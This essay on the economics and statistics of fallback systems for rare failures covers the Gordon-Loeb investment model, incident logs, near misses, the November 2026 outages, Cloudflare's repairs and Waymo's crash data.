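If coverage is 60% instead of 80%, the company loses $18,000 a year on the fallback. Doubling the extra harm to $4m leaves a net benefit of $104,000, so the fallback remains the best choice by a narrow margin. If the yearly cost rises by a quarter to $500,000, the fallback is still better than nothing but worse than drills.

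Coverage is probably the least reliable estimate. Engineers base it on past or imagined failures, but the trigger is most likely to miss the ones they haven't thought of. An error in the yearly cost is easier to notice because any overrun appears in the accounts.

The extra harm matters little here because the fallback fails in only one emergency out of ten. If it failed in three out of ten, it would be worth building only if H was below $0.5m. A company that can't test its fallback well should therefore choose one that does little damage when it fails.

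The same arithmetic gives the value of testing. In this example, each percentage point of q costs the company $10,400 a year. In the earlier example of hidden faults, moving from yearly to monthly tests cut q from about 0.05 to 0.004. That reduction would be worth about $48,000 a year here, or roughly $4,300 for each of the eleven additional tests.

Errors in several inputs can also add up. If the failure rate and the coverage are both 10% lower than the company thinks and the yearly cost is 10% higher, the expected benefit of $136,000 becomes a loss of about $21,000. None of these errors would be surprising, so the result supports the fallback only weakly.

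### Diminishing returns and the 37% limit

After deciding to protect a system, an operator has to decide when to stop spending. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, proposed a widely used model for computer security. A firm faces an expected loss of vL, where L is the loss from an attack multiplied by the probability that someone attempts one, and v is the probability that the attempt succeeds. Spending z reduces the probability of success from v to S(z, v), so the net benefit is

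[v − S(z, v)]L − z

Under the model's assumptions, each additional dollar reduces the risk, but by less than the dollar before. The firm should keep spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by one dollar.

In one of Gordon and Loeb's numerical cases, the expected loss is $400,000 and spending z reduces it to

$400,000 ÷ (1 + z/$100,000)

The first $50,000 spent on the fallback reduces the expected loss by about $133,000, and the second by about $67,000. A third $50,000 would reduce it by only $40,000, less than the amount spent. The firm should therefore spend $100,000, a quarter of the original expected loss.

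For two broad families of the function S, Gordon and Loeb prove that the best amount to spend is always below 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss. They also show that the most vulnerable system isn't always the best one to protect, because it may be so hard to secure that the money makes little difference. Likewise, spending on a fallback makes little difference if no affordable trigger can detect the failure.

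The 37% limit is a poor guide to how much to spend on a fallback. In the invented example, the expected loss without any measures is $1m a year, so a manager who applied the limit would spend no more than about $368,000 a year. The manager would therefore reject a fallback that saves $616,000 a year and costs $480,000, including the cost of spurious activations.

The limit doesn't apply to a fallback, which has a large fixed cost and protects nothing until it is finished. In the model, even a tiny sum reduces the risk, and Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that their result depends on having no new fixed costs. Later mathematical work traced the limit to a more general condition, that each additional dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. A fallback fails this condition because the last payment, which completes it, removes most of the risk after the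 earlier payments removed none.

In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson found counterexamples even without a fixed cost. If a firm can remove a threat completely, or almost completely, for a finite sum, the best amount to spend can approach 50% of the expected loss. When he relaxed a requirement about how smoothly the risk declines, it could approach 100%.

The limit also counts only the firm's own losses. Krutilla and colleagues describe an extension that includes harm to outsiders. If that harm is more than about 1.72 times the firm's own expected loss, the maximum worthwhile spending for society exceeds 100% of the firm's loss:

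(1 + 1.72) × 37% ≈ 100%

A driverless-car company that counts only its own lost fares and towing costs will spend too little on preventing its vehicles from blocking ambulances, unless regulators or courts make it pay for the delays.

Other extensions change how attacks arrive. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models an attacker who responds to the defence, and finds that the best spending can be as high as the entire potential loss. This matters for fraud, where criminals look for weak points, but not for a broken router. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks that come in bursts, where one attack makes another more likely for a while. In its simulations, a firm does better if it raises its spending after an attack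 than if it spends at a constant rate. The model describes an organisation that faces a very large number of attacks. A company with one failure in five years can't build a fallback during a burst, but it can put more staff on call and delay risky changes.

Gordon and Loeb's general point about diminishing returns still helps once a fallback exists. In the example, each additional ten percentage points of coverage are worth the same $77,000 a year, but they usually become more expensive because engineers deal with the easily detected failures first. Google's *Embracing Risk* warns that one step in reliability can cost 100 times as much as the previous step. It gives the example of a service with $1m in revenue, where raising availability from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth only

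$1,000,000 × 0.0009 = $900

That calculation treats every failed request as equally costly. Google notes that a constant low rate of errors and an occasional full outage can produce the same number of failed requests but affect a business very differently. An operator whose losses come mostly from rare failures therefore shouldn't use this calculation.

### What else the engineers could do

The cost in the formula should reflect the opportunity cost of engineers' time, which is the value of the work they would otherwise have done, even if this is higher than their pay. Google counts this opportunity cost as one of the two main costs of reliability, along with spare machines. Suppose the whole $400,000 in the example is pay. If the engineers could produce more than $536,000 of value a year on other work, the company should give them that work instead.

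The surge in security patching in 2026 has made this cost unusually high for many companies. AI tools now find many more software flaws, and staff have to assess, test and install the fixes. According to Observer (2026), Microsoft's security release in November 2026 covered 1,235 vulnerabilities, compared with 63 a year earlier. This comparison exaggerates the trend, because Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2025) called the earlier release "rather light". The research firm VulnCheck's yearly count may be a better measure. By November it had passed 100,000 published vulnerabilities, more than double the total for all of 2025.

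The Observer article, whose writer works with technology executives, describes security fixes, existing projects and new AI projects competing for the same people, often with nobody in charge of all three. Such a team may drop the fallback because no customer or executive is waiting for it. But the surge in patches can also make the fallback more valuable. In The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), a security company's technology chief says emergency patches go into core systems within hours, often without the full cycle of tests. Hasty changes can make the primary system fail more often, and they can also break an idle fallback without anyone noticing.

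Suppose the surge makes engineers' time 50% more valuable, so the fallback in the example costs $600,000 a year. The break-even failure rate then rises from 0.156 to about 0.22. If hasty patches also raise the actual failure rate from 0.2 to 0.25, the fallback is still worth building, with a net benefit of $90,000.

Nobody has established how much patching has raised failure rates. When a series of outages hit banks, airlines and other organisations in November 2026, experts and US officials suspected that patches were a major factor. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, attributed one of the outages, in a classified government network, to a patch. But he also told Congress there was so far no indication that the outages were related, and Microsoft blamed its own on a software defect combined with a surge in traffic and reduced server capacity.

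Companies may be able to free up some of that time by patching more selectively. VulnCheck knew of only 1,363 of the 100,000 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited, or about 1.4%. Attackers will exploit more of them, and a company can't know in advance which ones. Still, an internal reporting tool can usually wait longer for a patch than a payment system, and the engineers could use that time to test the payment system's fallback.

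### When one loss could end the organisation

The formula compares average losses, which can mislead an organisation that might not survive its worst year. Suppose two companies each hold $20m in reserves. One has a 20% chance each year of losing $5m, and the other has a 2% chance of losing $50m. Both lose $1m a year on average, but only the second can be bankrupted by a single failure. Its chance of bankruptcy within ten years is about 18%:

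1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

Gordon and Loeb exclude potentially catastrophic losses from their model because it assumes that the firm is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average outcome. They say this assumption becomes unrealistic for such losses. A firm that dislikes risk should spend more than the model recommends.

A useful second measure is the expected loss in the worst few per cent of cases, which risk managers call expected shortfall. To calculate it for the worst 5%, the company ranks all possible years by loss and averages the losses in the worst 5%. For the first company, every one of those years contains a $5m loss, so the result is $5m. For the second, two-fifths of them contain a $50m loss and the rest contain none, so the result is $20m. The result depends on the percentage chosen, and the second company's figure for the worst 2% would be $50m.

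The ranking in the payment company's example depends on the measure used. The following figures assume at most one failure a year and include the cost of the measures.

| Choice | Average yearly cost | Average cost in the worst 5% of years |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $1.000m | $5.00m |
| Drills only | $0.900m | $4.10m |
| Fallback only | $0.864m | $6.12m |
| Both | $0.908m | $5.22m |

The fallback has the lowest average cost but can lead to the largest loss from a single failure. In 1.6% of years, the primary system fails, the trigger detects it and the fallback makes things worse, for a loss of $7m. Without a fallback, no single failure costs more than $5m. A company that could survive a $5m loss but not a $7m one should probably choose the drills, even though they cost $36,000 a year more on average. It could also look for a fallback that stops safely when it breaks, which would reduce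 H.

Insurance can also reduce the worst losses. Krutilla and colleagues cite research in which insurance alone was sometimes better than insurance combined with security spending. But insurance can cover only financial losses, and it can't undo an injury or restore customers' trust.

Bankruptcy can also distort the company's calculation. A company with $20m in reserves can't pay for more than $20m of a $50m loss, and its customers and creditors bear the rest. If its managers count only what the company itself can lose, the average annual loss falls from $1m to $0.4m, and a fallback that would be worthwhile for everyone affected may look too expensive. If a failure could kill people, regulators often require operators to meet a tolerable-risk target before they compare costs.

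## What incident records can and cannot show

An operator's incident records can supply some of the inputs for the cost formula, including the failure rate, the coverage and the loss under manual repair. Staff usually write these records to help with the next repair, so an analyst first has to reorganise them and allow for unrecorded failures.

### From a log to an estimate

The first step is to define which events count. The payment company in the invented example might count every failure of its fraud checks that cost at least $100,000 in fraud or lost sales. For each failure, the company would record the cause, the repair and the loss, then ask whether the proposed fallback would have detected the failure in time and whether it would have contained it.

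Suppose the fallback is a short list of rules stored on each payment server. It takes over when the fraud model responds too slowly or the share of declined payments changes sharply. In this invented example, the company's log for the past five years contains seven failures.

| Failure | Loss | Detected in time? | Contained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model server crashed | $0.3m | Yes | Yes |
| Supplier changed its data format, so the model declined a third of payments | $1.2m | Yes | Yes |
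| Retrained model approved a new type of fraud for three weeks | $5.0m | No | No |
| Model replied too slowly during a sale | $0.2m | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong setting blocked customers in one small country | $0.4m | No | No |
| Network fault cut off both the model and the banks | $0.9m | Yes | No |
| Retrained model declined half of all payments | $0.6m | Yes | Yes |

The trigger would have detected five of the seven failures, an apparent coverage of about 71%. It would have missed the most expensive failure, and the five it detected account for only $3.2m of the $8.6m lost, or 37%. The cost formula multiplies coverage by the average loss, which is correct only if the trigger detects expensive failures as reliably as cheap ones.

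The company can also add up the savings directly. The four failures that the rules would have contained cost $2.3m, or $460,000 a year. Even if the degraded mode had cost nothing, the savings would have been less than the $480,000 a year that the company would spend on the fallback and its spurious activations.

Judging from the log, checking a small sample of payments by hand every day might have been a better investment. Staff might have noticed the new fraud after five days instead of 21 and gone back to the previous model. If the losses built up evenly, this would have saved about $3.8m, or $760,000 a year.

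All of this depends heavily on one incident, the three-week fraud. Without it, the trigger would have detected the failures that caused 89% of the losses. Seven failures are too few to settle the question.

The company also needs to count exposure, or how many chances the system had to fail. Suppose it processed 100 million payments in the first year, 300 million in the fifth and a billion over all five. Seven failures in five years is an average of 1.4 a year, but at seven per billion payments, the company could expect about 2.5 next year if it forecasts 350 million payments. Payments are a sensible measure of exposure to overloads, but for faults that retraining introduces, the company should count retrainings.

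An engineer who designs a trigger after reading the log will naturally make it catch the failures in the log. A fairer test is to set the thresholds using the older incidents and then try them on the newer ones, with only the data available at the time.

### Microsoft's 156 severe incidents

*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) applies this kind of classification on a larger scale, to all 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 in a Microsoft service that runs AI models for customers. Engineers assigned each incident to one of four causes and recorded the first action that worked. Microsoft's earlier study of generative-AI incidents covered the period up to February 2024.

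| First effective action | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring only | 75 | 48% |
| Hotfix (an urgent change to code or configuration) | 44 | 28% |
| More computing capacity | 15 | 10% |
| Restart | 14 | 9% |
| Sending traffic elsewhere | 7 | 4% |
| Deleting a deployment | 1 | 1% |

Monitors detected 115 incidents, or 74%, before a customer reported them. That percentage may overstate a fallback's coverage, because an alarm can arrive before the first complaint and still be too late to prevent most of the loss. The study also left out less severe incidents, including any that an automatic repair fixed before they became severe, so the data probably understate how often automatic repairs succeed.

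The 75 incidents that ended with monitoring only were temporary or cleared up by themselves, although staff still spent time on them. A fallback would have helped customers only if it could take over well before the service recovered.

The team used the classification to direct investment toward common causes. About 60% of the incidents began in the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and 40% of those were timeouts. The team responded by streaming partial answers, which keeps the connection active during long requests. Another 16% came from faulty model configuration, mostly missing or incorrect headers, the labels sent with each request. The team standardised the headers and added checks before release. Both investments made the primary system more reliable.

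The published classification counts incidents by cause but does not report the loss from each. A rare cause would be near the bottom of the list even if it led to a hundred times the loss of a timeout. Engineers who relabelled a sample of 31 incidents agreed closely with the original labels, scoring 0.89 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But when an incident had several causes, the rule was to choose the one mentioned first in the summary, so the label could depend on how the writer ordered the sentences.

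Staff mitigated three-quarters of incidents within about 32 hours in April, but within about 49 hours in May. Ranganathan and colleagues attribute the increase to manual work, especially hotfixes. They may be right, but they don't publish times for each type of repair. Most incidents in the sample were severity 2, and May had more of these than any other month. The service's workload was also growing, so staff may have taken longer because they had more to do.

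Their evidence for streaming is also suggestive. One customer's rate of timeout errors fell 83%, from 2.72% of requests in February 2025 to 0.47% in March, before the main study began. But the comparison covers only two months for one customer, whom the researchers chose as an illustration. The customer may have started sending shorter requests, or February may have been unusually bad. The researchers checked that no other repair or capacity increase overlapped with the change, and report similar improvements for other customers without giving figures. A stronger test would introduce streaming to customers in random order and compare those who had it with those still waiting.

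### Failures that records miss or distort

Some failures never enter a log because nobody notices them. An operator can estimate how many by using two independent methods of detection. Suppose monitors find 40 bad decisions by a fraud model, an audit by hand finds 20, and ten appear in both lists. The audit suggests that the monitors catch half of all bad decisions, so the estimated total is

40 × 20 ÷ 10 = 80

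The two methods together found 50, which leaves about 30 that nobody found. If both methods tend to find the same obvious mistakes, the true total is higher.

A rising count can also reflect growth in use or how the event is defined. Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) reports that leading AI services had 51 major disruption days between January and March 2026, compared with six in the same months a year earlier. Ookla, the company behind the outage-reporting site Downdetector, counted any day when complaints exceeded ten times a service's normal volume. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 days. If "normal" means the average over the whole period, a service that gained many users would pass the threshold more easily in 2026 even if it was just as reliable.

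The number of public data centre outages can rise while each site becomes more reliable, because there are more sites and more people notice when one fails. The research organisation Uptime Institute tracked 119 major public outages in 2024, its second-highest number since 2016, according to Computer Weekly's *Datacentre outages decreasing in frequency, Uptime Institute Intelligence data shows*. Yet its surveys found that outages were becoming less frequent, and its *Uptime Announces Annual Outage Analysis Report 2026* (2026) reports a fifth consecutive year of decline in the rate per site.

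Hindsight distorts the written explanation of an incident. Once investigators know the cause, the warning signs look obvious, and they may conclude that any sensible trigger would have caught the failure. In *Verizon outage report predictions*, Hochstein (2026) guards against this by publishing his guess about an outage at the telephone company Verizon before the company had explained it. He predicted that planned maintenance would turn out to have contributed. An operator could ask its engineers to record their own guesses before the cause is known, along with the signals they were watching.

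Surfing Complexity's *I am dreading our LLM-written incident report future* argues that writing forces people to find the gaps in their own understanding, and that they skip this step if a language model drafts the report. A fluent draft may also make an uncertain cause seem more certain than the evidence supports.

A quick response can make a dangerous failure look minor in the incident record. If a fraud model starts to decline every payment while an engineer happens to be watching, and the engineer switches it off within two minutes, the failure may go into the log as a minor incident with a loss of $2,000. The same fault at three in the morning might have cost $200,000. The operator should record both the actual loss and an estimate of what the loss would have been with an ordinary response time.

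### Near misses

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread the water level and reduced the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and after about 20 minutes someone worked out the problem and closed a second valve. Eighteen months later, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a plant of similar design in Pennsylvania. The operators there made much the same mistake with the reactor near full power, and part of the core melted.

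In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz suggested that organisations examine each rare event in more detail and from several points of view, and treat events that nearly happened as additional history. They also saw that a near miss is ambiguous. If two aircraft almost collide, one person may conclude that the system is dangerous and another that it works, because the pilots avoided the collision.

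People seem to treat a near miss as a success rather than a warning. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In one experiment, participants judged the manager of a spacecraft project that succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. The manager made the same decisions each time, but participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one and well above the one whose project failed. In another, participants decided whether to drive a simulated Mars rover when a storm might damage it. Those who learned that earlier drives had escaped damage by luck were more willing to take the risk, even though the stated odds had not changed.

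The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a more disciplined method called accident sequence precursor analysis. Its analysts start with the equipment that failed, assume that the remaining safeguards work with their usual reliability, and calculate the chance that the event would have damaged the reactor core. They call an event a precursor if that chance is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a large cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. The analysts put the chance of core damage at about six in a thousand.

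The payment company could use this method in a simpler form. Suppose it has three near misses on record, and its engineers judge that they had a 30%, 20% and 10% chance of becoming a $5m failure. The company might add these to the one failure that did cost $5m:

1 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.6

That would be 0.32 failures a year over five years. But this calculation counts some of the risk twice, because it treats an event as a whole failure when luck was bad and still counts a fraction of a failure when luck was good. The actual failure also needs a probability, based on what staff knew when the fault first appeared. If that probability was 50%, the total is 1.1 failures, or 0.22 a year. Both estimates depend on the engineers' judgment, but they let the company learn from four events instead of one.

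Organisations may still learn more from actual failures than from successes. *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai's study of the history of orbital rocket launches, found that launch organisations improved more after failures than after successes, and that what they learned from failures faded more slowly. The size of the failure also affected how well they learned. But a failed launch is impossible to overlook and normally leads to an expensive investigation. When a fraud model approves bad payments, the mistakes may go unnoticed and uninvestigated, so an operator can't assume that it will learn as much from its own failures.

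### What the outages of November 2026 prove

Operators also invest in response to other organisations' failures, especially when many happen at once. Between 12 and 17 November 2026, Microsoft's email service failed, the US aviation authority halted departures nationwide, and JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency all had outages. In the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’*, the founder of a technology company said that pure coincidence across so many critical systems was "statistically improbable" and suggested that the systems had something in common.

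Whether he is right depends on how often such outages normally happen. If they occur independently at an average rate of λ a week, the chance of six or more in a given week is

1 − e⁻λ(1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6 + λ⁴/24 + λ⁵/120)

If the average is one a week, the chance of such a week is about 0.0006, so it should come once in 32 years. If the average is two a week, it should come about once in 14 months. An analyst can therefore make the cluster look extraordinary or fairly ordinary by choosing which organisations are important enough to count.

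Nobody fixed the list of outages in advance. Free Press Journal's *Tech Outages* adds Claude, the software company Workday, an Amazon cloud region and United Airlines, which brings the total to ten. There are always many others to choose from. The monitoring service ThousandEyes counted 509 and 587 network outages worldwide in two consecutive weeks of July, according to Network World's *2026 network outage report and internet health check* (2026). In *All Those Glitches and the Law of Truly Large Numbers*, econjared points out that even very unlikely coincidences will happen given enough opportunities, but concedes that his examples assume independent events.

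The available measurements seem to conflict. MeriTalk (2026) reports that an official at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, compared the previous week's network outages with those of the 52 weeks before it and found them only "up a little bit." TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* (2026) cites an AI researcher, Rohit Krishnan, who found no sequence of outages as bad since August 2013. UA.News' *In the US, Downdetector recorded 6.4 million outage reports in a week* says Downdetector received 6.4 million complaints from the United States in the week to 17 November, four times the usual number.

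They can all be right because they count different things. Kehoe (2026), in *Microsoft Outage Exposes Concentration Risks in Digital Infrastructure*, explains that the fault was inside Microsoft's own platform and that the wider internet worked normally. A count of network outages might therefore miss the fault or count it as one event. The CISA official spoke on 18 November, so his "last week" may also have ended before the JPMorgan Chase and Apple outages.

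A single large failure can greatly increase the number of complaints. About 3.9 million of the 6.4 million complaints concerned Microsoft. Without them, 2.5 million remain, compared with about 1.6 million in a normal week. Some complaints also blame the wrong company. Reports of trouble with Gmail rose to more than 40 times their normal level, probably because messages to Outlook users were bouncing back.

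Even if the week was too unusual for chance, the outages need not have had one cause. Many companies may have been under the same pressure. Hurried security patches are one possibility. Rands in Repose's *Is Everything Broken?* suggests another, the large amount of complicated work that companies finish in the two or three weeks before Black Friday to prepare for the busiest shopping days. Comparing the week with the same weeks of earlier years would test that idea better than comparing it with the average week.

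Eadicicco (2025), in *Why it feels like your favorite websites keep going down*, reported on a similar cluster from a year earlier, with three widespread outages within a month, at Amazon, Microsoft and the network company Cloudflare. An analyst at ThousandEyes told her that the number of outages had stayed about the same, but more websites and applications had come to depend on the affected services. This suggests that, in the cost formula, the loss from each failure may be rising while the failure rate stays about the same.

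The payment company would learn little about its own fraud model from any of these counts, and more from the explanation of a single outage. Microsoft traced its outage to a defect that engineers had introduced in July. The defect caused no outage until November, when Teams traffic moved onto equipment shared with the email service while almost 14% of that equipment's capacity was out of use. The payment company could check whether its own fallback has only ever run with all its servers available.

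### Cloudflare's investment after two outages

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, invested heavily after only two incidents. On 18 November 2025, it failed to deliver much of its traffic for about two hours and ten minutes. On 5 December, it failed again for about 25 minutes, affecting 28% of the applications that use it.

The first outage began in Cloudflare's adaptive system for recognising automated visitors, or bots. Cloudflare constantly updates the system's learned models because attackers keep changing their methods. One automatic update produced a file that was larger than expected, and the software that read it crashed. The December outage began when engineers changed a security tool to protect customers from a newly discovered vulnerability.

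Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) identifies a weakness common to both. The company released new software in stages, first to its own employees and then to more and more customers, with an automatic rollback if something went wrong. Configuration changes skipped these stages and reached the whole network within seconds. Cloudflare's own security systems then blocked staff from some of the tools they needed to fix the problem. Many customers also could not log in to change their settings, because the login page depended on a Cloudflare product that was down.

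Cloudflare had only two incidents, but it had better grounds for acting than an observer of the November 2026 outages because its engineers could trace the same path from a bad change to a global failure in each case. Google had a similar failure on 12 June 2025. Its report, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, describes a policy change with blank fields that spread worldwide within seconds and crashed software that had no proper error handling. Google had released that software region by region, but the faulty part never ran until the policy change arrived. After Google's failure, Cloudflare could have asked whether its own network would survive a malformed file.

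The company put its repair programme, "Fail Small," ahead of all its other work. According to Cloudflare (2026), it took a little over two quarters. Most configuration changes now go out in stages, while software monitors their effects and reverses them if necessary. If a service can't read a new file, it keeps using the last one that worked. If that file is also unavailable, the service either lets traffic through without the missing function or blocks it, whichever is safer. Letting traffic through is probably better than an outage for a bot detector, but a fraud model that did the same would approve every payment.

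Cloudflare also prepared for manual repair by building emergency access to 18 important services and holding a drill with more than 200 staff on 7 April 2026.

Cloudflare claims that this work would have prevented both outages. That is plausible, because the new checks act directly on the faults that caused them. But engineers designed the programme in response to those two outages, so its effect on the next failure is harder to judge. Cloudflare had another outage on 20 February 2026, before the programme was complete, when some customers who bring their own internet addresses lost their routes to the internet. One outage during the work does not show whether the investment was worthwhile.

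Near misses would provide better evidence. Cloudflare reports more than 50 releases in seven days for one of its systems, but it has not published how many of those releases the new software stopped or how far each bad change had spread. With those figures, outsiders could begin to estimate the losses the software had avoided. They would also need to know the money spent, the work that other teams postponed, and any attacks that succeeded because a security update went out more slowly, which Cloudflare has not published either.

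### Public records of AI failures

An operator with few incidents of its own can use public incident databases to find failures to test its fallback against, but these databases are poor sources for estimating a failure rate.

The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project, collects reports of harm or near harm involving AI systems across many industries and countries, mostly from the news. A failure is more likely to appear if it is strange, affects the public or involves a famous company. A fraud-detection model that loses money without public notice may never appear. The database does not count the systems that operated without incident. News reports seldom include the technical details an engineer would need to decide whether a fallback's trigger would have fired.

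Crash reports for automated vehicles are more systematic. Since 2021, the US road-safety agency, NHTSA, has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system was in use shortly before or during the crash. The reports do not include total miles driven, so a company with many crashes may just have many vehicles. NHTSA also changed the reporting rules in 2025, including the threshold for minor damage, so counts from before and after the change are not directly comparable. The reports also leave out events without a crash, such as a Waymo vehicle blocking a dark junction in San Francisco without a collision.

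The European Union's AI Act covers more kinds of harm. As its rules for high-risk systems take effect, providers will have to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them. These include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The act does not require providers to report near misses or failures with only moderate losses, nor does it require authorities to publish each report. Even if authorities did publish them all, the payment company would probably find few comparable cases, because the act excludes systems for detecting financial fraud from its high-risk category for credit scoring.

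## How far a short operating history can be generalised

When a failure is rare, an operator's own records usually contain one example or none, which is consistent with a wide range of failure rates. A short calculation gives that range. Evidence from similar systems and from tests can narrow it if the assumptions behind using that evidence hold.

### The rule of three

Suppose failures happen independently at a constant rate λ. The chance of no failure during an exposure T is

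e^(−λT)

The 95% upper limit on the rate is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 ÷ T ≈ 3 ÷ T

When a system has run without a failure, the statistical rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on its yearly failure rate at about three divided by the number of years observed. After three years without a failure, the limit is about one failure a year. A system that failed more often than that on average would have had less than a 5% chance of getting through those three years without a failure.

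In the invented example of the payment company, the fallback beats doing nothing above 0.156 failures a year. To show with the same confidence that the true rate is lower, the company would need

3 ÷ 0.156 ≈ 19 quiet years

Three years without a failure are therefore very weak evidence against building the fallback. If the true rate is 0.2 failures a year, as the example assumed, the fallback is worth building, but the company still has a 55% chance of seeing no failure in three years.

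Observing one failure also leaves the failure rate uncertain. After one failure in three years, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 1.6 failures a year, and the matching lower limit is one failure in 58 years.

### Systems too reliable to test

In their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued that testing cannot feasibly show that aircraft software and other life-critical software is reliable enough. A common target for the most dangerous failures in civil aviation is one in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that software meets this target would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years. With 1,000 computers running at once, it would still take 342 years. Butler and Finelli also argued that combining several versions of a program would not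 solve the problem, because engineers would have to show that the versions fail independently, which would take another infeasible test.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They considered an observer who begins with no view about the failure rate and then watches a system run for a time T without failing. If the observer treats all rates as equally plausible at the start, the chance that the system survives a further time t is

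T ÷ (T + t)

Three years without a failure give only an even chance of another three. Littlewood and Strigini considered adding other evidence, such as the quality of the development process, but did not think it would be enough to show that a system meets the most demanding reliability targets.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same formula to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so showing that driverless cars do no worse takes

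ln 20 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

If people do die in crashes with self-driving cars, the test distance needed grows quickly. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) cites RAND's figure of about five billion miles for showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers. Over that distance, the expected number of deaths is about 54 with human drivers and 43 with the cars. In a shorter test, a 20% difference could be due to chance.

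### What Waymo's 271 million miles show

*Safety performance of the Waymo rider-only automated driving system* (Victor, Kusano and colleagues) reported no injuries in Waymo's first million miles without a human driver. By the rule of three, the upper limit was therefore about three injury crashes per million miles. Waymo now reports 0.67 per million, though the definitions may differ. At that rate, a fleet has about an even chance of completing a million miles without an injury.

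Waymo's *Safety Impact* covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. That is close to RAND's 275 million, but the record isn't free of deaths. *Data*, a local news report on Waymo in Phoenix, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo vehicle, fell into the road and died after being struck by another car. Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes. Its comparison also leaves out freeways, where the company has driven little.

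Waymo has now driven far enough to support conclusions about many other kinds of crash. The next table compares its crashes with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance on similar roads.

| Kind of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury, at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury, front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Injury, with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
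| Injury, with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Injury, with a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death, all types | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed, secondary crash | 30 | 19 | Not significant |
| Airbag deployed, head-on | 13 | 9 | Not significant |

A result reaches statistical significance sooner when the crashes are common or the difference is large. Head-on crashes with an airbag deployment are rare, and Waymo had nine when about 13 were expected. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have nine or fewer about 17% of the time, so the difference is not significant. The result for secondary crashes, which follow an earlier collision, narrowly misses significance.

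In three areas, Waymo reports no crash with a serious injury or death. The rule of three separates them:

| Area | Miles | Upper limit per million miles | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1m | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1m | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6m | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The clean record in Los Angeles is strong evidence that Waymo is safer there than human drivers, and the one in Austin is borderline. The one in Atlanta is very weak evidence, because human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over the same distance.

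These are the company's own figures, though it uses published methods. The largest peer-reviewed comparison it cites, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by insurers, did an independent check covering about 50 million driverless miles. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind a person would normally report to the police. Compared with human drivers, the crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

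IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other company because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. IIHS researchers also had to read the crash descriptions and classify them by hand. Their study, *Rise of the machines*, calls this method unsustainable as fleets grow.

### Borrowing evidence from similar systems

Few operators have a record as long as 271 million miles, but they may know how similar systems have performed. Suppose fraud models at other companies had 4 serious failures in 40 system-years. The payment company has different customers and engineers, so it gives this experience one-quarter weight, as if it were 1 failure in 10 system-years.

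The gamma–Poisson model combines that experience with the company's own record. It assumes that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate. A gamma distribution describes what the company believes about the rate, with two parameters that behave like a number of failures, a, and a number of years, b. To update its belief, the company adds its own k failures and T years:

mean rate = (a + k) ÷ (b + T)

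If the system has run for three years of its own without a failure, its mean failure rate is 1/13, or 0.077 a year. If it has failed once in those years, the mean is 2/13, or 0.154 a year, which is almost exactly the break-even rate. The next table shows how much the weight matters.

| Weight given to the other systems | Mean rate after no failure | Mean rate after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| One-fifth | 0.073 | 0.164 |
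| One-quarter | 0.077 | 0.154 |
| Full | 0.093 | 0.116 |

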